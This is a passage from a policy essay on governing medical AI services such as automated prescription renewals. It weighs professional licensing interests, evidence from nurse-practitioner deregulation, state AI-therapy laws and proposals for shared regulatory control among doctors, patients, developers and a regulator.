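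But it gives doctors a central part in deciding which tasks they keep, and it sets no level of evidence at which software should take over a task. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that physicians "have to be in the loop". He asked whether anybody with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Most people probably wouldn't, but that doesn't show who should renew a prescription for a blood-pressure drug.

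Economists have long suspected professions of using such power to protect their incomes. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that medical licensing keeps the number of doctors down and their fees up. Better evidence comes from states that let nurse practitioners work with less supervision by doctors. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that this lowered the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 percent, with no sign of harm in infant deaths or malpractice premiums. The study is good evidence that doctors' rules can be too strict. It is only weak evidence that patients would be safe with no licensed person at all, because nurse practitioners are themselves licensed and the study's safety measures are crude ways to judge the quality of a check-up.

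When Illinois restricted AI therapy, the state announced that the law would protect both patients and the jobs of its "qualified behavioral health providers", according to MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025). Supporters of licensing medical AI have interests too. The Cicero Institute, which blames resistance to medical AI on economic fears, supplied the template for many of the licensing bills. Its founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the software company Palantir. These interests are a reason to ask both sides for better evidence, but they don't show whether a particular law makes patients safer.

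American law already limits how far a profession may protect itself. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that such a board can violate competition law unless the state actively supervises it. A medical board that tried to shut down an AI service on its own authority might face the same challenge. Utah's board avoided that problem because it could only advise, but this also let the state start Doctronic's pilot without the board.

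Shared control would lie between these two arrangements. England has gone some way towards it for the legal profession by requiring a majority of non-lawyers on the Legal Services Board, which oversees lawyers' regulators. Under the AMA's accompanying roadmap, patients would define what care should achieve, doctors would lead changes in clinical practice, and developers would build the tools. This resembles the division Collins and his colleagues proposed between technical and political questions, but the roadmap leaves open who decides when the groups disagree.

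For prescription renewals, doctors and pharmacists could list the facts that the software must check, such as a recent potassium test. Patients could help decide how much extra risk, if any, to accept for a renewal at three in the morning. The regulator would require the evidence, publish it, and suspend the service if unsafe renewals passed an agreed limit. If every group had a veto, one of them could block a safe service for years, so the regulator would also need the power to overrule the doctors. If it used that power, it would have to explain its reasons publicly.
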